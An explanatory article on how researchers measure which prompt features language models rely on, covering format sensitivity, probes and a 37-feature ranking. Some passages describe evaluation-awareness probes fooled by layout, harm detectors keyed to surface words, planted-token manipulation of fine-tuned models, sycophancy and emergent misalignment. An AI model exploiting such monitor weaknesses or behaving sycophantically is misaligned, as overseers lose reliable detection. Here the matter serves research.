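# Which prompt features pretrained language models find salient, and how this is measured

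## What does it mean for a prompt feature to be salient to a language model?

A prompt feature is a property that a language model's input text has or lacks, such as being in Spanish, containing source code or addressing the reader as "you". Every text has many such features, and two of them may always occur together in the examples a model learns from. Relying on either one would then work equally well on those examples. The more the model relies on one feature rather than the other, the more salient that feature is to it.

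Suppose someone wants a model to separate computer code from ordinary prose. They fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. In their set, every passage with code is in Spanish and every passage of prose is in English. The model soon labels new passages of both kinds correctly. If it is then given English code, it will label it as code if it has learned to tell code from prose, but as prose if it has learned to tell Spanish from English. Both rules fit every training example, so the examples don't determine which one the model learns.

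In an informal study of feature strength from August 2026, the model relied on the language feature. Nothing in the examples favoured that rule over the others, so the preference must have come from the model and the training method. Much of the evidence on which features models prefer in such cases comes from this one study, and its author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of its conclusions is wrong.

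### From text to labels

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. To write text, it selects a likely token, appends it and repeats the calculation. A pretrained model, or base model, has learned only by predicting the next token in a very large collection of texts. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that govern its computations, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests paired with good responses, so it usually answers when given a question. A base model may also answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

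*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can perform almost as well as a version further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, when its answer has to open with two prescribed tokens. The base model may therefore already have been capable of a behaviour that appears after such training. Similarly, a feature preference found in an instruction-tuned model may date from pretraining, and we can tell only by comparing it with the base model.

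A base model can classify text without any added components. The prompt contains a passage and a question about whether it belongs to category X or category Y, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the two letters as the next token. The model still has to learn the rule that links passages to letters. Fine-tuning changes the weights until the right letter becomes probable. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and instead puts a few labelled examples in the prompt before the new passage, and the model continues the pattern.

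A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token at each layer as it processes a text. The experimenter records the activations for a set of labelled passages and trains the probe to predict the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and gives one label if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it is below.

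Log-odds measure how strongly any of these classifiers favours a label. If label X has probability *p* and label Y has probability 1 − *p*, the log-odds of X are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Zero nats means even odds. Four nats means odds of *e*⁴ to 1, about 55 to 1, or a probability of roughly 98 per cent for X, and minus four nats means the same probability for Y. When a language model chooses between two letters, the log-odds are the logit of one letter minus the logit of the other, since converting logits into probabilities divides both by the same total. Log-odds also make differences between very high probabilities easier to see than percentages do. For example, 99 and 99.99 per cent correspond to 4.6 and 9.2 nats.

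### A definition by behaviour

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, defined this idea precisely and called it "feature bias". Take two rules, *h*₁ and *h*₂, that each assign a 0 or a 1 to any text. Both rules match the labels on the training examples, but they always disagree on the test examples, so the classifier's label for a test example matches exactly one of them. In their illustration, the prompt contains favourable film reviews labelled 1 and unfavourable restaurant reviews labelled 0. A favourable restaurant review is then a conflict case, which should get a 1 by sentiment but a 0 by topic. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, favoured sentiment over topic by 92.4 to 7.6 per cent, or odds of about 12 to 1 (log-odds of 2.5 nats).

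Salience is how readily a model relies on a feature when another feature explains the same examples equally well. In the opening example, the model relied on language over code, but it might rely on some other feature over language, so "language is salient" means that the model relies on language over many other features. Pairwise tests on conflict cases can show whether such results form a consistent ranking. Salience also depends on how the model learns, since a probe and a fine-tuned model might rely on different features even when they learn from identical passages.

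The requirement that both features explain the examples equally well matters because a model that relies on the more accurate of two cues is only following the evidence. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the correct label, from its availability, the ease with which a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial data from pairs of hidden quantities, setting the predictivity of each and amplifying one relative to the other. When both quantities indicated the correct label 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor. An image network behaved the same way when the two features were the colours of a circle and a square and one shape was larger.

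Salience is close to what this scheme calls availability, when features are equally predictive. In the artificial data, the experimenters set availability directly, by increasing a multiplier or enlarging a shape. How available "is in Spanish" or "contains a lie" is to a language model depends instead on what the model learned in pretraining, and an outside observer has to infer it from the model's behavior.

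### What salience is not

Sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when one feature of the input changes and the rest stays the same. *Quantifying Language Models’ Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studies it for prompt formatting, and *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) still describes language models as highly sensitive to small changes in wording and layout that preserve meaning. Measuring sensitivity requires no labelled examples and no competing feature. A model can be insensitive to a salient feature, or sensitive to one that isn't salient. For example, a competent model still answers 56 when "What is 7 times 8?" is translated into Spanish, so its answer to this question is insensitive to language. The same model may rely entirely on language to choose between two labels when the examples of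 one are in Spanish and the examples of the other are in English. Conversely, a stray space before the answer might disturb the arithmetic and yet never determine the model's choice of label when another feature also predicts the labels.

Salience also differs from the presence of information in the activations. If a probe can recover a property, the activations contain it. But probing alone does not show that the model uses the information to produce its output, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a clear example. On trials where a model had picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

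A more direct way to tell presence from use is to remove part of a model's activations and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, while it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer incorrectly. They split its activations into thousands of components, then ranked these by how closely they aligned with an existing truth probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True-or-False answer responded to them. The top components in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing shared components changed the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed, while removing components that ranked high only for the probe changed it on 6 per cent. When they chose the components on one half of the statements and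 tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The distinction between presence and use is therefore real in this model, though the first figures probably overstate it.

Researchers use probes to measure both presence and salience, which can cause confusion. When the training examples vary the two features independently, a probe's accuracy on one of them measures that feature's presence. To measure salience, researchers train the probe on examples where the features always occur together, then test it on examples where they conflict. The feature that the probe's predictions follow is the more salient one for that kind of classifier.

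Other researchers use "salience" for the importance of individual tokens to one particular output, and their methods colour each word of an input according to how much it contributed. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to the same model and a single film-review sentence. The word "eastwood" received the highest score from one method, the lowest from two and a middling score from the fourth. Even a perfect method would suit only some prompt features. It could highlight a planted code word, but when a whole passage is in Spanish, highlighting every word tells the reader very little. Bastings and colleagues therefore restricted their tests to shortcuts made of particular words. Before they could judge whether the methods highlighted the right words, they had to show from the model's behaviour that it relied on them. A model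 trained with the planted words scored close to 100 per cent on texts where only those words indicated the label, while a model trained without them scored 50 per cent.

Finally, salience can mean what a model treats as important in a document's content. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by having 13 models summarise the same documents at lengths from 200 words down to 10 and checking which information remains. In summaries of clinical trial reports, the subject of the study remained even at 10 words, while the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly at 100 words or more. A feature can matter for classification without being salient in this sense. If all the reports printed in capital letters in a training set belonged to one class, the capitals could well decide the label, though no sensible summary would mention them.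 The same work found that the importance ratings models gave when asked directly did not match what their summaries kept. If this result also holds for the features that decide labels, asking a model which feature it relies on is a poor substitute for a test.

### Why it matters which feature wins

When people confound two features in a classifier's training data, it is usually by accident, because they use whatever examples they can get. One example from the August 2026 study is a detector for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose that in every available example the model is sycophantic exactly when the user seeks validation. A detector trained on these examples may learn to recognise validation-seeking users instead of sycophancy. It would then do very well on similar examples but miss sycophancy towards users who don't seek validation.

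Something similar has happened with probes for "evaluation awareness", a model's capacity to tell a test from ordinary use. These probes are usually trained to separate standard benchmark questions from real user requests, which also differ in layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on such data, using the activations of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and then rewrote user requests in benchmark layout, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classed 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as evaluation, but none of a set of conversational test items. A second probe, trained on data that mixed layout and context, misclassified 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. The activations evidently contained information that separated the two contexts, but the first probe had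 relied on layout. It is less certain what that information was, because the second probe's test prompts came from the same collections as its training prompts, and it may have learned to tell the collections apart.

Detectors of harmful requests show the same weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes built for this purpose learned mainly the phrasing of instructions and certain alarming words, and that they often flagged harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

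The risk applies to the model's own behaviour as well as to classifiers. If a model learns to exploit security flaws when a prompt tells it to, but that instruction appears only in cybersecurity exercises, it may learn to exploit flaws whenever a task looks like such an exercise. There is some evidence that the form of training examples affects how a learned behaviour carries over. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that start to misbehave more widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. Changing the format of the training prompts while keeping their content considerably changed the extent of the misbehaviour. The experiment did not test cases where format and a rival feature predict different behaviour, so it leaves open whether the behaviour comes to depend on format.

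## What does changing one prompt feature at a time show?

The simplest way to measure a model's sensitivity to a prompt feature is to change the feature and compare the model's answers before and after. An experimenter might put a question in capitals, replace a colon with a dash, rewrite a plain list as JSON (a data format that uses braces and quotation marks) or translate the whole prompt.

The comparison can use either accuracy or the probabilities the model assigns to the answers, and the two may give different impressions. Suppose a new layout lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1 nat on every question. The model still gets a question right if its log-odds fall from 4 nats to 3, but gets it wrong if they fall from 0.5 to −0.5. The change in accuracy therefore depends on both the size of the effect and how many questions the model was only narrowly getting right.

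### The spread between the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues made this kind of comparison systematically for formatting. They started with a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. A format consists of fields, such as a passage and an answer. Each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. A line break, semicolon or other mark joins the fields. Multiple-choice options also need a numbering style, such as A, B, C or I, II, III, and a wrapper, such as round or square brackets.

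Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalisation. For example, "PASSAGE - " can replace "Passage: ", but "Text: " can't, because a different word might change the meaning. The grammar also rules out combinations that few people would write. If the options change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes to match.

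For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers drew 10 equivalent formats at random. Every prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new item to solve. The examples and their order stayed fixed, so only the formatting varied. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points across models and numbers of examples. The largest gap, the often-repeated figure of 76 points, came from LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model.

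Testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the spread, since adding formats can widen it but never narrow it. Testing hundreds of formats on every item takes a lot of compute, so Sclar and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options whose value is uncertain. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy, draws one value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of items, and updates that format's distribution. They used half the evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 evaluations, this came within 1 point of the true spread among 320 formats, while dividing the evaluations evenly among the formats came within 4 points.

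Searching 320 formats in this way gave a median spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, but the researchers scored the two models differently. For LLaMA-2, they checked whether the right answer was the most probable of the valid options. They couldn't see GPT-3.5's full probabilities, so they checked whether its written answer began with the right text. Written answers usually produced larger spreads in their other experiments, so the difference between the models may be even larger than it looks.

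The LLaMA-2 models and Falcon-7B are pretrained, judging by their names, while Falcon-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 are instruction-tuned. Both groups were considerably sensitive to formatting.

### What a single change does

Some of the largest effects came from tiny edits. In one task, the model had to classify a passage by the type of stereotype it contained, choosing from four answers. Accuracy was 82.6 per cent without a colon after each descriptor, but 4.3 per cent with one. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so the colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

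These figures come from ranking the valid options. When Sclar and colleagues instead scored written answers on the same task, the effect of the colons reversed, with accuracy at 61.2 per cent with them and 33.2 per cent without. A written answer can fail because the model produces none of the valid options, and this explains much of the variation in written scores. For Falcon-7B, the correlation between accuracy and the share of valid answers was about 0.93. Across all tasks, 24 per cent of single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points when written answers were scored, compared with 11 per cent when the options were ranked.

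To rank formatting features by how much they matter, the researchers scored 500 formats on each of 31 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, grouped the formats by one feature at a time and looked for groups whose middle 50 per cent of scores didn't overlap. By this measure, numbering styles differed on 45 per cent of tasks, separators on 43 per cent and capitalisation on only 3 per cent. Yet changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case in one format raised accuracy by 10 points, so capitalisation can evidently matter a lot in combination with other choices, even if it has no consistent effect of its own.

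The effects also transfer poorly between models. A format that beat another with LLaMA-2-7B also did so with LLaMA-2-13B only 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The figure for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version was 61 per cent. Even within one model, the best prompt varies from item to item. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, attributes 54 per cent of the variability on individual examples, and over 70 per cent on some tasks, to the interaction between the phrasing and the example. An average effect of "using capitals" can therefore hide large effects in opposite directions.

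It is also hard to change only one feature. JSON needs more characters than plain text, so switching to it lengthens the prompt. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) addresses this by padding prompts to a fixed number of characters and recording how many tokens each one contains. In 140,000 outputs from four instruction-tuned models, sensitivity to format still differed sharply between models. Translation, which the grammar of Sclar and colleagues doesn't cover, is a more extreme case because it replaces nearly every token and may change length, idiom and difficulty at once.

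### Newer models

Seleznyov and colleagues used the same kind of formatting variation to compare ways of making models less sensitive to it. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks. They don't label the models as pretrained or instruction-tuned, but their appendix describes fine-tuning as starting from an instruction-tuned model, so the results may not hold for base models.

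The most effective remedy was batch calibration, which significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models. It estimates how strongly a model favours each answer on average over a batch of items, then subtracts that preference from the scores. Its success suggests that much of a format's effect is a general tilt towards one answer, rather than a change in how well the model understands each item. Consistent with this, the method lost more accuracy than the alternatives when 90 per cent of the items belonged to one class, presumably because it subtracted a preference that was correct.

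Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy but significantly reduced its spread across formats in only one model. The method of getting the answer from the model affected the spread more. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points when the model wrote out its answer and 1.5 points when the researchers ranked the options.

On a subset of ten tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models, both since superseded:

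| Model | Average spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 |

The larger models' spread could still reach 8 to 10 points on individual tasks. The paper says these models are more robust because they are larger, but they also differ from the small models in training data and post-training, so size may not be the only reason.

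In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) started with models that were certainly pretrained only, the base versions of two Llama and two Qwen3 models. They fine-tuned these on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. Their templates differed in wording and structure as well as punctuation. With every training method, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40 to 57 per cent of performance.

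The researchers scored answers by their overlap with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.051 before fine-tuning, largely because it didn't follow the prompt format, so a small spread between templates at that stage would have shown little more than that they all failed. After ordinary fine-tuning with one template per dataset, its worst template scored 0.210. Training on many templates, with only one in each batch, raised this to 0.363. For 57 to 64 per cent of the weights, the changes for at least two templates went in opposite directions, so the model partly learned the same tasks as different ones when the template changed. This conflict was strongest in the earliest layers.

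However, these results are for fine-tuned models and don't show how sensitive the base models were to individual features. The 2023 measurements on LLaMA-2 and Falcon-7B are older but still provide more direct evidence of that sensitivity.

There is less evidence on Markdown and JSON. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML, which found that no format was best for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that GPT-4 was less sensitive to the choice. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) studied the format of the answer and found that asking for structured output made open-weight models worse at reasoning and writing, while most recent closed models showed little or no loss. Asking for structured output adds a second job to the task, so this result doesn't measure sensitivity to the layout of the input.

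Wording matters as well as layout. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance was associated with lower variance. They attribute the lower variance to specialist vocabulary and explicit instructions. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

### Scoring individual tokens

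Token attribution applies the same idea within a single prompt by scoring individual tokens. The removal method deletes or masks a token and records how the model's output changes. If *L* is the log-odds of the model's chosen label, the score of token *i* is *L* for the full text minus *L* for the text with that token deleted or masked. A score of 2 nats means that the token multiplied the label's odds by about seven.

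Gradient methods avoid running the model again for every token. At its input, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient for a token is the list of rates at which *L* changes with each of these numbers. One common score multiplies each number by its rate and adds up the results, and another uses the overall size of the gradient.

Neither method works well for a property of a whole passage, such as its language. For example, a classifier might give label X log-odds of 4 nats whenever most words in a passage are Spanish. Removing any one word from a passage of 200 Spanish words leaves 199, so *L* is still 4 and every word gets a removal score of zero, even though language alone determines the label. If each word instead contributed equally to the 4 nats, each would score 0.02, which is easy to mistake for noise.

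The word "función" is both Spanish and a programming term, so a high score shows that the word mattered but not which of these properties made it matter. Removing larger groups of words would produce larger scores but wouldn't solve this problem. To separate the two properties, an experimenter has to change one across the whole passage and preserve the other, for example by translating the text while keeping its subject.

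### What models keep in a summary

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, the summarisation study introduced earlier, also involves removing information, but the model selects what to leave out. The study uses clinical trial abstracts, related-work sections from language-processing papers, discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and meeting transcripts. A model generates questions that such texts typically answer, such as what treatment a trial tested. Another model answers each question from the full document and splits the answer into separate claims. A question's score is the share of those claims that a summary supports. If a question still scores well when the summary is very short, the summarising model treats the answer as important.

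A model's ranking of the questions barely changed when it summarised the same documents again, with an average correlation of 0.98. Models from the same family didn't consistently produce more similar rankings than models from different families, so the rankings seem broadly shared.

The mismatch between the summaries and the models' own importance ratings is partly noise. The ratings correlated with the summaries at 0.33 on average, and at 0.56 for the best model, but repeated ratings by the same model correlated at only 0.45 on average. Noise can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o's ratings were fairly consistent, at 0.76, but correlated with its summaries at only 0.50.

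The match with human judgement was weak too. Eighteen experts rated the same questions, and their ratings correlated with the summaries at 0.24 on average, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that selected content at random. The experts often disagreed, which limits how well any model could match them. On meeting transcripts, where their agreement was highest at 0.60, several of the stronger models reached 0.51 to 0.59. On clinical trials, though, the experts agreed at 0.46 and the models reached only about 0.25, so the experts' disagreement doesn't explain the whole gap.

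None of these results show which feature would decide a label, because the models had no labels to learn.

### Why sensitivity doesn't settle which feature wins

Unlike the summaries, sensitivity tests cover features such as capitals and language. If putting quiz questions in capitals reduces a model's accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, while translating them into French reduces it only to 89, the model is far more sensitive to capitals than to language. But such results don't predict which of the two a model would follow.

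Now someone fine-tunes the model to sort passages into two classes. Every passage in class X is in English and in capitals, and every passage in class Y is in French and in lower case. Let *c* be +1 for capitals and −1 for lower case, and let *l* be +1 for English and −1 for French. In the simplest case, the trained model's log-odds for X are

*ac* + *bl*,

where *a* and *b* are the weights that it has learned to give to capitals and language. In training, *c* and *l* are always equal, so the log-odds are *a* + *b* for class X and −(*a* + *b*) for class Y. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 1, the model favours the right label by 6 nats every time. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 5, it does exactly the same.

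A French passage in capitals distinguishes the two cases. The log-odds that it belongs to X are *a* − *b*, which is +4 nats in the first case and −4 in the second. The first model therefore assigns it to X with a probability of about 98 per cent, and the second assigns it to Y with the same probability.

We can't tell from the quiz results which model we have. Capitals may have hurt accuracy because they split familiar words into unusual tokens and made the questions harder to read. That doesn't necessarily make capitals easier for the model to associate with a label than French is. We can learn about salience by changing one feature only after the model has learned from examples in which both features vary together. The change then creates a conflict case, which is what pairwise tests use.

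## Which features rank highest, and does the order hold across model families?

The fullest ranking of prompt features comes from the August 2026 study of feature strength, a post on the forum LessWrong called *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*. It compared 37 features in pairs using Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In each of these contests, a classifier (either a fine-tuned version of the model or a linear probe) learned from examples in which the two features always occurred together, and then labelled conflict cases. The margin of a contest is the average log-odds, in nats, by which the classifier favoured one feature's label over the other's on those cases. From the margins, the study calculated one strength per feature, chosen so that the difference between two features' strengths predicts the margin between them. The classifier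 should therefore follow the stronger feature in each pair.

The strongest features include leetspeak, which replaces certain letters with digits ("leaves" becomes "l34v35"), and language, which in this study means Spanish or English. The weakest include lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's mention of being an AI. The study charts the strength of every feature, but its text covers the features in between in much less detail.

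| Kind of feature | Number | Examples | What the study's text reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text properties | 3 | leetspeak, capitals, language | Leetspeak and language are among the strongest |
| Surface features | 4 | source code, exact figures, negation, asides in parentheses | Code loses to language |
| Style and voice | 10 | emotional tone, hedging, first person, direct address | Emotional tone and first person beat lying |
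| Discourse structure | 6 | questions, commands, stories, arguments | Argument against a planted string can go either way |
| Planted marks | 7 | one inserted word, a random string, an emoji, a set opening sentence | Many are stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the activations suggests |
| Content and behaviour | 7 | lying, harmfulness, sycophancy, refusal, medical topic | Most of the safety-relevant ones are among the weakest |

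The study itself groups the features a little differently. It counts language as style, and it counts capitals and leetspeak as triggers because a program can apply them mechanically.

### Why lying ranks so low

In most of the study's data, a passage counts as lying if it makes at least one clearly false claim. A model could easily miss one false sentence among several true ones, so lying's low rank might only reflect how mild the lies were. To check this, the author rewrote the passages so that every sentence was an extravagant falsehood. One rewritten passage states in a flat tone that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides.

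When lying was set against emotional tone, the classifier still classified passages by tone. It assigned the flat, false passage about tides to the unemotional class at 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1, and a gushing but accurate passage about the human skeleton to the emotional class at 10.4 nats. In a similar pair of passages that set lying against first-person voice, it classified by voice, with margins of 8.0 and 8.8 nats. For features that can vary in intensity, strengthening the weaker feature shifted fine-tuned classifiers towards it by 3.7 nats on average. That is enough to reverse a close result, but the largest margins were still 10 to 30 nats.

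An older paper, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, suggests one explanation. It compares how easily a classifier can extract two features from its input, one that should determine the label and one that is spurious. In tests on simple sequences of symbols, the model needed almost no examples that separated the two features to reach zero error when the intended feature was as easy to extract as the spurious one, for example whether the sequence contained a particular symbol. When the intended feature was harder to extract, such as whether the first and last symbols matched, the model failed even with strong evidence against the spurious feature.

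Lying and sycophancy plausibly belong with the harder features. To recognise a lie, a model has to compare a claim with what it has learned, and to recognise sycophancy, it has to compare a reply with a user's mistaken claim. Emotional language can be recognised from the words alone. AI self-reference doesn't fit this explanation well, since phrases like "as an AI" are easy to spot, yet the feature ranks near the bottom. It may be weak because it usually occupies only a few words of a long passage.

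Planted marks are an exception to that second reason. A planted word takes up even less of the passage, yet many planted marks are strong when the model is fine-tuned. Their rank therefore depends heavily on the training method, and a single ranking for both probes and fine-tuned models would misplace them.

*LoRA Users Beware* (2025) gives independent evidence that fine-tuned models rely on such marks. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all the existing ones. A few planted tokens were enough to manipulate the resulting model. The experiment supports the claim that planted marks can be strong, but it doesn't show where they rank because it didn't compare them with features such as language or tone.

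*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) also offers some independent evidence that content has a weak influence. It reports that models learn to associate certain sentence patterns with certain subject areas because the two occur together in training data. This association can sometimes override a prompt's meaning, in which case the model again follows form over content. However, the result concerns sentence patterns that none of the 37 features isolates.

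Near the bottom of the ranking, which feature wins in fine-tuning sometimes depends on the orientation, meaning which value of one feature is paired with which value of the other in the training examples. This happens with sycophancy against parenthetical asides, sycophancy against hedging, and argumentative structure against a planted string. One strength per feature can't represent these reversals, because it assigns each pair a single winner. The author reports them as exceptions, and they occur almost only in fine-tuning.

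The safety-relevant features are weak in probes largely regardless of which layer the probe reads. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference rank near the bottom at every layer, but harmfulness and refusal vary more in rank in the middle layers.

### Direct address and tags

Second-person address (speaking to the reader as "you") is one of the 37 features. Its strength appears only in the study's chart, and the text includes no discussion of its rank. The author has released the code, so others can repeat the contests.

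The result for first-person voice is weak evidence of how direct address would rank. It shows that a change of grammatical person can rank above lying, as most features probably do, but not whether "you" would rank above code, hedging or a planted word. Direct address also overlaps with other features. A command addresses the reader even when it omits the word "you", and so do many questions. The study defines direct address, commands and questions separately, but a model trained on natural text would often encounter them together.

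The list contains no XML tags, metadata fields or Markdown headings. The closest items are an opening sentence ("For general reference."), a closing sentence ("This concludes the passage.") and a signature line with the author's initials. Like tags, they have an exact form and a fixed position.

But a tag does more than this, because it usually encloses a stretch of text and names its role, such as a document or a user's question. Tags are also common in pretraining data, since web pages and data files are full of them, whereas models have no particular reason to connect "For general reference." with anything. An opening tag might therefore be stronger than the opening sentence because it is familiar, or weaker because a model has learned to disregard markup in favor of the text inside. We couldn't determine which even from an exact rank for the opening sentence. Source code, another of the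 37 features, has punctuation similar to markup, but the study compares a passage containing code with ordinary prose, not the same prose with and without tags around it.

Nobody seems to have published another pairwise ranking that covers tags or direct address. The work on inductive biases described above tested pairs of features in several pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. Each of its 20 pairs matched an intended feature, based on one of three grammatical phenomena such as subject-verb agreement, against a spurious feature based on particular words, length, plurals or tense, so the design didn't rank all the features against each other. The pairwise tests by Si and colleagues, which compare sentiment with topic, also cover only a handful of features.

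### The order in other models

The feature-strength study repeated part of the ranking in four other models. Two are larger models from the same family as Qwen3-1.7B. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B belongs to a different family and splits text into tokens differently. OLMo-2-7B, from the research institute Ai2, was trained on a different collection of texts.

The author compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the items and ignores the distances between them. If *d* is the difference between an item's places in two rankings of *n* items without ties, the correlation is

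1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For probes, the correlation between Qwen3-1.7B and each of the other models was 0.98 or 0.99. For fine-tuned models it was lower:

| Model | Correlation for fine-tuning | Typical shift in place, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 4.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 5.6 |
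| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 6.4 |

The last column is the square root of the average *d*², calculated from the formula assuming the correlation compares two lists of 37 features. For the probes, the same calculation gives a shift of only 1.5 to 2.1 places, compared with about 15 for two random orders.

Two rankings can have a high correlation even if they order many features with similar ranks differently. If two models' rankings put the same features in the top, middle and bottom thirds, but the order within each third was random, their correlation would still be about 0.89. The fine-tuning results could therefore reflect agreement only on rough bands. A correlation of 0.98 requires much closer agreement, roughly equivalent to matching seven bands of five features each.

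The small number of contests also limits precision. Each comparison used 100 pairs, about 15 per cent of the 663 in the full study, so each feature took part in five or six contests on average rather than about 36. That is enough to show that leetspeak is strong and lying is weak, but not to reliably separate two features of similar strength, especially if they were never paired with each other.

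The data are too uncertain to show that size changes the fine-tuning order more than family does, even though the largest and smallest Qwen models agree least in the table. With 37 items, an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.67 to 0.91 for a correlation of 0.82 and about 0.85 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.92, so the two overlap. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the strengths are themselves estimated from few contests.

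Noise may also make the fine-tuned models appear to disagree more than they do. When two features are nearly equal in strength, retraining the same model on the same examples sometimes changes which feature it learns. In about 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs on near-ties, the model learns neither feature and gives almost every text the same label. Two fine-tuning rankings from the same model would therefore not agree perfectly. Some of the gap between 0.82 and 1 must come from this instability, but we can't say how much without a figure for how well repeated rankings from one model agree.

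The agreement across families is compatible with Sclar and colleagues' finding that the effects of formatting transfer poorly between models. They measured sensitivity to details such as colons and line breaks, whereas the 37 features include much larger differences, such as a change of language, and many pairs are several nats apart.

A result from requirements engineering, the work of establishing what software must do, suggests that models do respond alike to some broader properties of prompts. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) ranks linguistic features by how useful they are for predicting a model's performance from the prompt. The rankings for any two of the five models correlated at 0.86 to 0.95. The proportion of compound expressions was the most consistently harmful feature, while variety of vocabulary hardly mattered for any of the models. Some features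 were important only for particular models.

Like the formatting results, this concerns sensitivity more than salience. It makes the agreement in the feature-strength study less surprising, but it can't confirm that language or leetspeak ranks highest.

### Larger models and the safety features

A larger model might recognise lies and harmful advice more readily, which could raise the rank of safety-relevant features. The contests involving these features were therefore repeated in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with 27 billion parameters, using the same passages and fine-tuning method. All the safety-relevant features became stronger in fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained a good deal and became more competitive, while the others gained less and mostly remained weak compared with features unrelated to safety. The gains were generally smaller when measured with probes.

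The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, since Qwen3.6-27B also belongs to a later generation than Qwen3-1.7B and presumably had different training data. A small model of the newer generation might therefore also rank harmfulness higher than Qwen3-1.7B does. The Qwen3-32B run is a better test of size because it stays within one generation, but the author doesn't report the safety features separately for it.

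Ordinary training data provides similar evidence about model size. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studies Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that were instruction-tuned on the same examples. These examples contained accidental links between prompts and answers. For instance, the models learned to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian, to omit an introductory remark when a request contained "Write a Python function", and to use a particular format for solutions to mathematics problems when the prompt gave a character's backstory.

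All three sizes learned these links to a significant degree. The 8-billion-parameter model followed them most consistently, but there was no other clear trend. The reliance on incidental features therefore persisted across a fiftyfold increase in size. These tests don't set one feature against another, so they don't show whether the order of strengths changes between 8 and 405 billion parameters.

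### Chat format and other kinds of training

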